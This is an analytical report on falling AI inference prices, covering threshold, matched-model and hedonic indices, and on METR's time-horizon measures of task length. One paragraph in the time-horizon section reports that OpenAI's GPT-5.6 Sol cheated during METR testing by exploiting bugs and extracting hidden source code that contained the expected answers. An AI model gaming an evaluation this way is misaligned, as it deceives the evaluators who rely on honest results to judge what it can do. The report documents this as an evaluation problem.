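An average price drop of 13-fold a year can include very different rates. If the price of reaching one score falls 85-fold in a year and the price of reaching another falls 2-fold, the average on a log scale is 13-fold.

Roodman and Bye report that the price of a score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% per quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by 32% per quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. If the slowdown is gradual, a typical new score should get 100 to 140 times cheaper in its first 18 months, compared with 47 times at a steady 13-fold a year. The age of the score therefore explains some of the 725-fold fall, but not a large part of it. That part may be specific to that benchmark and score, and writers are likely to choose a striking case as their example.

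The price of reaching a new score may fall quickly because the first company to do so can charge a premium until its rivals catch up. Pplware notes that Emberson and Roodman suggest this explanation but don't test it. If it is correct, some of the early fall comes from lower profit margins rather than lower costs of running models.

Another reason is the shape of the frontier. Prices fall fastest where extra spending adds the fewest points, which is often near the record score. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year in their highest band of GPQA-Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. They suggest that techniques such as distillation may have helped the stronger models more.

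### The comparison with older technologies

Epoch AI compared its estimate with the price histories of four other technologies, which Pplware gives as yearly factors:

| Technology | Period | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|---|
| US household electricity | 1892–1973 | 1.05-fold |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16-fold |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.51-fold |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84-fold |
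| AI at a fixed score | 2023–2026 | 13-fold |

Epoch AI describes the price of a fixed AI score as falling four times faster than the price of DNA sequencing and 54 times faster than the price of electricity. These multiples are ratios of the logarithms of the yearly declines. AI's price fell 13-fold a year and DNA sequencing's fell 1.84-fold, so the ratio is ln 13 (2.56) divided by ln 1.84 (0.61), or about four. Kurzweil's prices for dictation software fell 1.36-fold a year, which would rank between the declines for batteries and computing, although nobody held the software's accuracy fixed.

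The series cover very different periods. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the computing series ends in 2001 and the electricity series in 1973, while Epoch AI has tracked AI prices directly only since 2023. Three years of AI data may not include the slow periods that are part of an average over several decades.

The method also favours AI. A kilowatt-hour was the same product in 1973 as in 1892, whereas the AI average keeps adding scores that models have only just reached, and the prices of those scores fall fastest. A fairer comparison might use scores that are at least two years old. Their prices were still falling 4.7-fold a year, much faster than the price of DNA sequencing, so AI probably still ranks first, but by a smaller margin.

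### Scores at a fixed price

Many customers have a fixed budget instead of a target score, so they care how much better a model the same money buys each year. On GPQA-Diamond, progress was only about half as fast when cost was held constant, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the best scores available on small budgets had levelled off.

Cost mattered much less on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Verified, record scores, measured in log odds, rose only 12% faster than frontier scores at a constant cost. In one comparison on AIME, a 10-cent model reached about the level that a $1 model had reached three months earlier. At that pace, prices would fall 10,000-fold in a year, which shows how unreliable a single comparison is. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that mathematics and coding gained more from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers to problems,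 and that this training doesn't directly make the model more expensive to run.

When Gundlach and colleagues looked only at the record-holders on GPQA-Diamond, adjusting for cost made no difference to the rate of progress. But there were only seven of these models, and their costs rose over time, so a regression can hardly separate the effect of cost from the effect of time. The evidence for a slowdown at fixed cost comes mostly from the larger group of 53 data points from the frontier.

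Meanwhile, the cost of running record-holding models has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, making some tests very expensive. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. Some models cost thousands of dollars to run on SWE-bench Verified, and Gundlach and colleagues worry that this will price academic groups out of independent testing.

In a talk called *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier described how falling prices make it harder to prepare for new abilities. A reasoning model does better when it spends longer on a problem, so finding out what it can do is expensive. But the same ability soon becomes cheap. If the price falls 13-fold a year, a $3,000 task will cost about $230 after one year and $18 after two. An evaluator who can't afford the test now may have little time to prepare before many people can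 afford to use the ability.

### What could distort the price

A threshold series shows what a customer would pay if they always switched to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it came out. According to Pplware, Epoch AI acknowledges that real customers don't do this. They therefore save less than the series implies.

The model is only part of the cost of finished work. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that such work also involves retries, checks, and a person who approves the result. Suppose a job needs $1 of inference and $5 of human checking. If inference gets 13 times cheaper, the total falls from $6 to $5.08, or about 15%.

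Another reader reasonably asked how much of the fall was due to AI companies selling at a loss. Talking Points Memo's *Losing Money But Making It Up in Volume* quotes a report that OpenAI and Anthropic cut the prices of their newest models by as much as half while the cost of building AI kept rising.

A subsidy changes how fast prices fall only if it grows, and it would have to grow enormously to explain three years of falling prices. A 13-fold yearly fall compounds to about 2,200-fold over three years. If companies charged the full running cost at the start and half of it at the end, the running cost fell about 1,100-fold, which is still 10-fold a year. If they charged only a tenth of the cost at the end, it fell sixfold a year. Over a single year, however, a new half-price offer would turn a 6.5-fold fall in costs into a 13-fold fall in prices, so subsidies are a serious problem for short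 series such as Cottier's fastest-falling ones.

Contamination can also make prices appear to fall faster, because later models have had more chances than earlier ones to see the questions. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* describes OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, one of Gundlach's three benchmarks. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI also found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems it examined, and in February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

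A contaminated test can distort a price trend even when it ranks models correctly, because a price index depends on how far apart the models are as well as on their order. When Zhu left out the benchmarks flagged for contamination, the ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings, but the price index changed by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

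Developers may also tune small models to well-known tests without using the actual questions. Phi 4 sets the final price in nine of Cottier's 21 series, all based on science, mathematics or programming tests. It appears in none of the four series based on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Its price of 12 cents would have made it the cheapest model at GPT-4 Turbo's level there, so it either had no rating or had one that was too low. This is a reason to be careful with series that end with Phi 4, though it doesn't prove that Microsoft tuned the model to the tests.

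Even so, tuning to fixed tests is unlikely to account for most of the fall in prices. Chatbot Arena has no fixed list of questions to learn, and prices fell at least as fast there. Cottier's data imply that the price of matching GPT-4's Arena rating fell nearly 80-fold a year, compared with 40-fold for its score on GPQA-Diamond. The price of matching GPT-4 Turbo fell about 240-fold a year on Arena and 47-fold on GPQA-Diamond. Developers can still tune a model to please Arena's voters, for instance with longer or better-formatted answers, but memorising exam questions would do little to raise its rating.

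## Price indices that adjust for quality

The threshold method tracks only the cheapest model at each score, but a statistical agency wants to know how prices changed across the whole market. That is hard to measure when a product improves and its price stays the same. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with a more capable model at the same price, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*. Customers got more for their money, so in a sense the price fell.

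A matched-model index leaves out improvements that come from new models. It compares each model's price with its price a month earlier and averages the changes, usually with a geometric mean. Comparing a model only with itself keeps quality constant. But a new model has no earlier price, so it joins the comparison in its second month, and its advantage over older models never affects the index.

A hedonic index uses regression to estimate how much more customers pay for a better model, and then how prices change at constant quality. Here are three invented models, with prices per million tokens:

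| Model | Capability | Price in January | Price in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $2.00 | $1.96 |
| B | 2 | $8.00 | $7.84 |
| C | 2 | Not on sale | $2.00 |

In January, model A cost $2 and model B cost $8. Both then became 2% cheaper, and a new model, C, matched B's capability at a price of $2. A matched-model index, which compares only A and B with their own earlier prices, falls by 2%. A hedonic regression on all five prices finds that one more unit of capability makes a model about 2.7 times as expensive, and that prices at constant capability fell by 34%. The estimated fall is limited because B is still on sale at $7.84 and counts as much as C. The threshold method drops B when C arrives, so the price of a capability of 2 falls by 75%, from $8 to $2.

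The hedonic result depends on better models costing more. If A and B had both cost $2 in January, the regression's estimated value for capability would have been close to zero, and C's arrival would hardly have changed the index.

### Computers and microprocessors

Statisticians faced the same problem with computers. Since the 1980s, the US national accounts have adjusted computer prices using hedonic methods, which measure quality by characteristics such as speed and memory. These methods can overstate a fall in prices. Feenstra and Knittel (2004), in *Re-Assessing the U.S. Quality Adjustment to Computer Prices*, suggest that people who expect future software to be more demanding buy a more powerful computer than they need today, so some of the measured quality is of no use to them yet.

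Microprocessors are a closer parallel to AI models. Intel used to cut the prices of its older chips as better ones came out. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) report in *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* that every desktop chip Intel introduced in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year. The same was true of about 60% of chips introduced from 2004 to 2009, and about 20% of later ones. Up to 2004, the official US index, which uses matched models, fell even faster than the hedonic indices. From 2009 to 2013, it fell by only 6% a year, while the hedonic index that Byrne and colleagues preferred fell by 42%.

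The official figure is hard to believe because the average list price of new chips fell by 11% a year between 2000 and 2013, with no sign of a slowdown towards the end, even though the chips were getting faster. Their price at constant quality must have fallen even more steeply. Byrne and colleagues couldn't tell whether Intel had stopped discounting old chips or whether its list prices no longer matched what customers paid.

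They also found that the results depend heavily on how quality is measured. Clock speed, the number of basic steps a chip performs per second, was a good partial indicator of performance for years, but it stopped rising in about 2004 because faster chips got too hot. Intel kept improving performance in ways that clock speed didn't capture, such as putting several processors on one chip. A hedonic index based on clock speed and other technical specifications began to fall more slowly, much as the official index did, while one based on performance tests kept falling quickly.

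### Zhu's index of AI prices

Zhu has built both kinds of index for language models. The November 2026 version of the study uses 21,024 monthly list prices for 3,208 models, mostly from archived web pages. The prices run from February 2024 to August 2026, and the main results cover January 2025 to July 2026. Only 500 of the models also have a place on Zhu's capability scale, so the hedonic index leaves out most of what is on sale. The regression is

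log p = α + βθ + δₜ

plus an error term for each price, where:

- p is the list price per million tokens of one model from one provider in month t, with input tokens given three times the weight of output tokens
- α is a constant that sets the general level of prices
- θ is the model's capability, estimated from its benchmark scores
- β is the premium for capability, or how much log p rises when capability rises by one standard deviation
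- δₜ is the month effect, which shows how high prices are in month t at constant capability

Zhu builds the index from the changes in δₜ. He fits the regression to 13 months of data, keeps the change between the last two months, then moves forward a month and repeats. This allows the premium for capability to change over time. A model that was one standard deviation more capable cost about 2.2 times as much in the first 13 months, but only about 1.6 times as much in the last 13.

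| January 2025 to July 2026 | Yearly change in log price | Yearly change |
|---|---|---|
| Matched-model index | −0.07 | −7% |
| Hedonic index | −0.51 | −40% |
| Part due to average list prices | +0.07 | +7% |
| Part due to rising capability | −0.58 | −44% |

The last two rows add up to the hedonic index. Existing models got slightly cheaper, but the average list price of the models on sale rose because the models that joined the market cost more than the ones that left. The average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.46 standard deviations in 18 months, so the whole fall in the quality-adjusted price comes from better models.

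The 95% interval for the hedonic index runs from 0.11 to 0.89, a fall of 10% to 59%. The estimate also depends on how Zhu handles the uncertainty in each model's capability. The method Zhu chose in advance flattens the link between capability and price, which makes the fall look smaller. Two other methods give 0.75 and 0.89. Leaving out possibly contaminated benchmarks lowers all three estimates, to between 0.34 and 0.38. The six central estimates therefore range from 0.34 to 0.89, a fall of 29% to 59% a year. Two of their intervals include zero, but all six estimates are more than four times the matched-model rate.

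Most of the fall came in a few steps, and February and September 2025 account for half of it. Models already on sale contributed almost nothing in either month. In September, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, two small OpenAI models, accounted for about 64% of the drop. In February, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 accounted for about a third, but that month's drop is harder to interpret because eight of the fifteen models added to the data were older ones with no previously recorded price.

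From January to July 2026, the index rose by 0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28. The 40% yearly rate therefore averages a fall of more than half by December 2025 with seven flat months, which makes it a poor basis for a forecast. Starting the series one month later, after the February step, lowers the yearly log rate from 0.51 to 0.43.

Adding August 2026 raises it to 0.73, the figure in the first version of Zhu's study. But August is the only month whose prices came from live web pages, and the change of source replaced 286 of July's 295 listings, although the median price of models present in both months didn't change. Zhu was right to drop August, even though this meant overriding a rule set in advance.

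Another limitation is that every listing counts equally, however many people use it. An 80% price cut on a very popular model would lower an unweighted matched-model index of 300 listings by only about 0.5%. Zhu could check the effect of usage for only 56 models, using 2025 data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. At constant quality, their prices fell about 7-fold in a year with equal weights and about 22-fold when weighted by tokens used. The matched-model index for the same 56 models rose. The sample is small and unusual, but it suggests that the prices of heavily used models may have fallen much faster than 40%.

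The indices also measure the price of tokens, not of finished work. To estimate a price per task, Zhu multiplied list prices by the number of output tokens each model used in Artificial Analysis's tests. Three versions of this index, which cover different months, show log prices rising by 0.31 a year, rising by 0.79 and falling by 0.48, but all the intervals include zero. Artificial Analysis had counted the tokens only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply the same counts to every earlier month. Zhu has withdrawn the first version's result because the data don't establish it, and it is still unclear whether the quality-adjusted price per task rose or fell.

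### The OECD's index and two simpler estimates

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has its own quality-adjusted price index for AI models. It covers text models and other kinds, such as image and audio models. André, Bétin and colleagues (2025), in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*, report that the index fell by about 80% in two years. Zhu dates the fall to between March 2023 and January 2025, which works out to 58% a year (0.88 in logs). For text models alone, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports a fall of nearly 80% from January 2024 to April 2026, or about 50% a year.

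Both rates are within Zhu's range, but they support it only weakly because the periods and models differ. The OECD's data grew from 22 text models to 453 over those 27 months, so the index covers a very different market at the end than at the start.

There is also a problem with how the OECD describes its price measure. Reasoning models charge for tokens that the customer never sees, and the OECD's *AIKoD data* gives a formula that is meant to adjust for this:

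price = 0.75 × input price + 0.25 × output price × r

Here r is the number of tokens in the final answer divided by all output tokens, including the hidden reasoning. Suppose a model costs $10 per million output tokens and writes four hidden tokens for each visible one. Then r is 0.2, and the formula reduces the output price to $2. But the customer pays $50 for a million visible tokens, which is the price divided by r. If the OECD uses the formula as written, reasoning models look much cheaper than they are. The ratio may simply be inverted in the description.

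*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from April 2026, argues that hedonic methods suit AI poorly because they need a stable set of product characteristics, whereas AI often improves in jumps. The paper instead divides the token price of leading models by their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a capability scale from Epoch AI. It finds that from March 2023 to March 2026, token prices fell by 24.5% a year and capability-adjusted prices by 38.5%.

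The second figure looks too high for this method. The draft reports that scores on the scale rose by 8 points a year until April 2024 and by 15 a year afterwards, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 130 in June 2024. That implies a rise from about 119 to 156 over the three years, or roughly 30%. The token price fell from $45 to $21, so the adjusted price should end near $16, but the draft gives about $8. With the smaller adjustment, the fall is about 31% a year. Haskel, one of the four economists who wrote the draft, also gives the fall as 30% in a short summary of the work (Haskel 2026).

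Dividing by a capability score is questionable because the scale has no natural zero. A score of 150 is 15% higher than one of 130, but adding 100 to every score would reduce the difference to 9% without any change in the models. Zhu's regression avoids this problem, since adding a constant to every capability score changes only α. Bontadini and colleagues also exclude DeepSeek-R1 from their trend because, they argue, its price was a new company's attempt to break into the market. But cheap new models accounted for most of the fall in Zhu's index, and customers could buy them whatever the seller's motives were.

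A different approach is to sort models into price tiers and make no adjustment for quality. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, fits a separate exponential trend to each tier, using 62 launch prices and other milestones:

| Tier | Halving time of price | Fall per year | Variation explained by the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 1.10 years | 47% | 19% |
| Mid-range | 1.55 years | 36% | 31% |
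| Flagship | 3.59 years | 18% | 3% |

Prices fell steeply for cheap models, while flagship prices hardly followed a trend. Du attributes the weak flagship trend to the high prices of reasoning models. OpenAI, for example, charged $15 per million input tokens for its reasoning model o1. DeepSeek-R1, a rival reasoning model, cost $0.55.

The tiers make these rates hard to interpret. Du defines a flagship as a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so a model whose price falls to $5 or less leaves the tier. Du also seems to have applied the definitions inconsistently. The mid-range tier should stop at $5, yet its fitted trend starts at about $61, and Du's example of mid-range progress begins with GPT-4 at $30. The flat flagship trend probably reflects how companies price their best models, but it doesn't show that those models' abilities stay expensive, because a cheaper model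 may soon match them.

### Why the rates differ so much

The three headline rates are easier to compare in the same units:

| What the figure follows | Log rate per year | Percentage fall per year | Fall as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing models (Zhu) | 0.07 | 7% | 1.07-fold |
| The range of models on sale (Zhu) | 0.51 | 40% | 1.7-fold |
| The cheapest way to reach a fixed score (Epoch AI) | 2.56 | 92% | 13-fold |

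On a log scale, Epoch AI's rate is five times Zhu's hedonic rate and about 37 times the matched-model rate. As in the example with models A, B and C, part of the difference arises because the rates measure different things. The matched-model rate tracks the prices of existing models, which rarely change. The hedonic rate covers the whole range on sale, which improves as new models come out but still includes older models that are worse value. Epoch AI's rate tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score, which can change completely when a single model comes out.

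This can't be the whole explanation, though. Zhu also tracked the price of the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, which is much closer to Epoch AI's question. That price fell only about 1.6-fold a year (0.46 in logs) for the median capability of January 2025, and 2.3-fold a year (0.84 in logs) for the 75th percentile.

The estimates also cover different periods. Epoch AI's starts in 2023 and includes the very fast price falls of early 2024, before Zhu's main results begin. Gundlach and colleagues, whose data start in April 2024, found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year. But prices for some scores kept falling very fast after early 2024. In Epoch AI's example, the cost of one GPQA-Diamond score fell 725-fold over almost the same months that Zhu's index covers.

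Zhu's main index uses the price per token, while Epoch AI uses the cost of completing a test. If a new model reaches an old score with a tenth of the tokens, its cost on the test falls tenfold even if its token price stays the same. Models that reason at length use more tokens, so their cost on the test can rise even if the token price doesn't.

The choice of scores probably matters as well. Zhu's two levels were already common in January 2025, whereas Epoch AI's average includes newly reached scores, whose prices fall fastest. But even for two-year-old scores, Epoch AI's rate of 4.7-fold a year is about twice the faster of Zhu's two rates on a log scale. Zhu's data can't resolve the rest of the disagreement because they include prices per task for only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier from April 2025 to July 2026.

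### Which rate to use

The fixed-score rate is the one to use for forecasting when a new ability will become widely affordable. For that purpose, it doesn't matter that most customers pay more than the lowest price. The forecast should also allow for the score's age, because prices fall faster than the average of 13-fold a year for a score that a model has just reached, and more slowly for an old one.

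For a company that has built a product around one model and doesn't want to switch, the 7% fall is the best starting point for a budget. Prices do sometimes drop suddenly. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% in the summer of 2026. A company willing to switch models can save much more, but it should compare the cost of finishing its own tasks rather than token prices. The OECD warns that AI agents use so many more tokens per task that the cost of using AI may rise even as token prices fall.

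A statistical agency needs something like the hedonic index because it has to convert total spending into a quantity. If spending on AI models doubles in a year while prices fall by 7%, customers buy about 2.1 times as much AI as the year before. If prices fall by 40%, they buy 3.3 times as much. Using the 13-fold fall would give 26 times as much, which would be correct only if everyone always bought the cheapest model that achieved the score they needed.

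The US Bureau of Labor Statistics prices software in the consumer price index with matched models and no hedonic adjustment, according to Zhu. Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) report in *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation* that from November 2025 to March 2026 software added more to core US inflation, relative to its historical average, than ever before. To build a good hedonic index for AI, an agency would also need data that Zhu mostly lacked: the prices customers pay after discounts, how much they use each model, and monthly counts of the tokens each task takes.

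## The length of tasks that AI can complete

Task length measures how large a job a model can finish, while prices measure what it costs to get a result that some model can already produce. The best-known measure of task length is in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR chose length because AI agents, which use tools to carry out a series of steps, seemed to struggle more with stringing steps together than with any single step. Forecasters quickly adopted the resulting chart. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

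### From success rates to a task length

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe the full method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. A medium-sized task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes), and one of the long ones is to make a financial testing tool run 30 times faster (eight hours).

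Researchers timed professionals with about five years' experience on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. They estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable human times. Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and software marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which gives the chance p that a model succeeds on a task of length t:

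p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which METR calls its 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

Suppose that an invented model gets these results:

| Task length | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 90% | 9 to 1 |
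| 30 minutes | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| 4.5 hours | 25% | 1 to 3 |
| 13.5 hours | 10% | 1 to 9 |

Tripling a task's length cuts the odds of success to a third, so β is 1. The odds are even at 90 minutes, which is the 50% horizon, although the model never attempted a task of that length. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, or 22.5 minutes.

A horizon of 90 minutes refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of completing a particular 90-minute task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always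 failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord considered a simpler model, in which a long task is a chain of steps with the same risk of failure at each one. Success would then decay exponentially with task length, and the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. The real gap is wider, probably in part because tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty.

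### Doubling times and the 2026 updates

Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. Over that period, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, so the choice of success rate hardly affected the doubling time.

In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31. The new set lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made recent progress look faster:

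| Models and tasks | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | 207 days | 166–240 | 3.4-fold |
| From 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 129–211 | 4.6-fold |
| From 2023, enlarged set | 131 days | 107–161 | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024, original tasks | 109 days | not given | 10-fold |
| From 2024, enlarged set | 89 days | not given | 17-fold |

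The starting year matters at least as much as the tasks. METR thinks the added tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two sets may have slightly different underlying trends.

By spring, the best models had reached the end of the enlarged set. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these horizons from METR's data file, with 95% intervals:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
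|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is nearly twice as long as Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but its 80% horizon is shorter, so which model is ahead depends on how much reliability one needs. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

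Cheating made the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested it in June, the model often exploited bugs or broke the rules, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures, which is METR's standard practice, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

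In November, METR published a new version with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. This doubling time is much shorter than the original estimate but longer than the 89 days METR had found for models since 2024.

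### How precise the horizons are

The estimate for Opus 4.6 shows how sensitive these measurements can be to a few tasks and to the shape of the curve. METR (2026) examined it in March, after correcting a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. That could be a sign of contamination, but Anthropic said it hadn't trained on those tasks. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning problems of a kind that Opus 4.6 handles especially well.

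A model's 50% horizon can also fall when the model does better. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Without those failures, the fitted curve could drop more steeply, so it reached 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are likely to have the largest overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. One attempt to correct for this lowered those horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

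Lee (2026) argues in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact, since nobody could put a firm upper limit on Opus 4.6's time horizon. METR's David Rein agreed that the measurement is noisy: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, answered critics on METR's website in January (METR, 2026). He accepted that individual horizons are imprecise, but defended the long-run trend, which changes little even if one horizon is far off. Horizons grew from two seconds to 110 minutes, almost 12 doublings, so if o3's true horizon were half the estimate, the average doubling time would be only about 9% longer. The same error would change the doubling time more over a shorter period. Kwa also passed on a colleague's warning that, because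 the lengths of most long tasks are estimates, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

### What task length adds to a test score

Most benchmarks cover such a narrow range of difficulty that early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. METR measures tasks by how long they take humans, whether seconds or days, so it can put GPT-2 and a 2026 model on the same chart. Human time is also easier to interpret than a rise from 60% to 70% on a benchmark, because most people have some idea of the difference between an hour's programming and a day's.

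Task length works as a measure of AI progress only if a long task is more than a collection of short ones. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem and the next step depends on earlier attempts.

Kwa and colleagues found signs that agents had improved at this kind of work. They read 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by the later model o1. GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of its attempts, while o1 did so in two. But o1 gave up too early in half of its failed attempts, though these failures were on harder tasks than GPT-4's.

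However, doubling the task length doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve they fitted also predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's did.

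Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But their result may explain part of the apparent acceleration in 2024, since the best models were crossing the flat stretch around then. Lee gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024.

### Differences between domains

METR's tasks are mostly about software, so *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) applied a similar method to nine existing benchmarks. On science questions, competition mathematics and programming, the best models had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. METR's original result for software was therefore fairly typical of these areas.

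Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, but they were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. On one of the two benchmarks, 75% of the failures that its creators examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks, so the short horizon may be due more to poor tools and perception than to poor planning. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months, though METR had to use a different method to measure it.

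These figures are rougher than the ones for software. Many of the benchmarks had no measured human times. For some, METR had only an overall score, so it assumed that success rates fell with task length as steeply as they did on its own tasks. The figures also leave out most of the economy. For example, the benchmarks hardly test the main skills of management or nursing, two of the most common highly paid occupations in the US.

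In some domains, length is the wrong measure. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes long and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, but this doesn't mean the model could do 17 hours of work, because a question about a long video may need no more steps than a question about a short one. Price can also be the wrong measure. In a collection of freelance programming jobs, the fee didn't predict whether o1 could do the job, and Kwa still doesn't know why.

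### Messier work

Real work usually has less clear instructions than METR's tasks and isn't scored automatically. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves of the tasks. This is some evidence that the trend extends to real work, although even the messier tasks were scored automatically. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their output as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

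Training may widen this gap. If a program can mark a task, AI companies can also use that task for reinforcement learning, so progress on such tasks may be unusually fast. METR attached a similar warning to its November assessment of Anthropic, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR's November update tested judgement more directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but they suggest that a model with a week-long horizon on programming can still do poorly on much shorter tasks of another kind.

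The human times also depend on who does the work. METR's testers, like new contractors, had no previous knowledge of the code. On a small set of METR's own software problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code, and AI performance was in line with the contractors' times. A job that takes an experienced employee an hour may therefore count as a task of five hours or more.

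The strongest recent criticism is Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses data from inside AI companies to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. If the companies' figures are for employees who know the code, the contractor effect could shrink these gaps to between about two- and eightfold. That would still be a large error for anyone planning to hand work to an agent without checking it.

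Naam also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than the extrapolations. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures that allow a rough check:

| Estimated human time | Completed without help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
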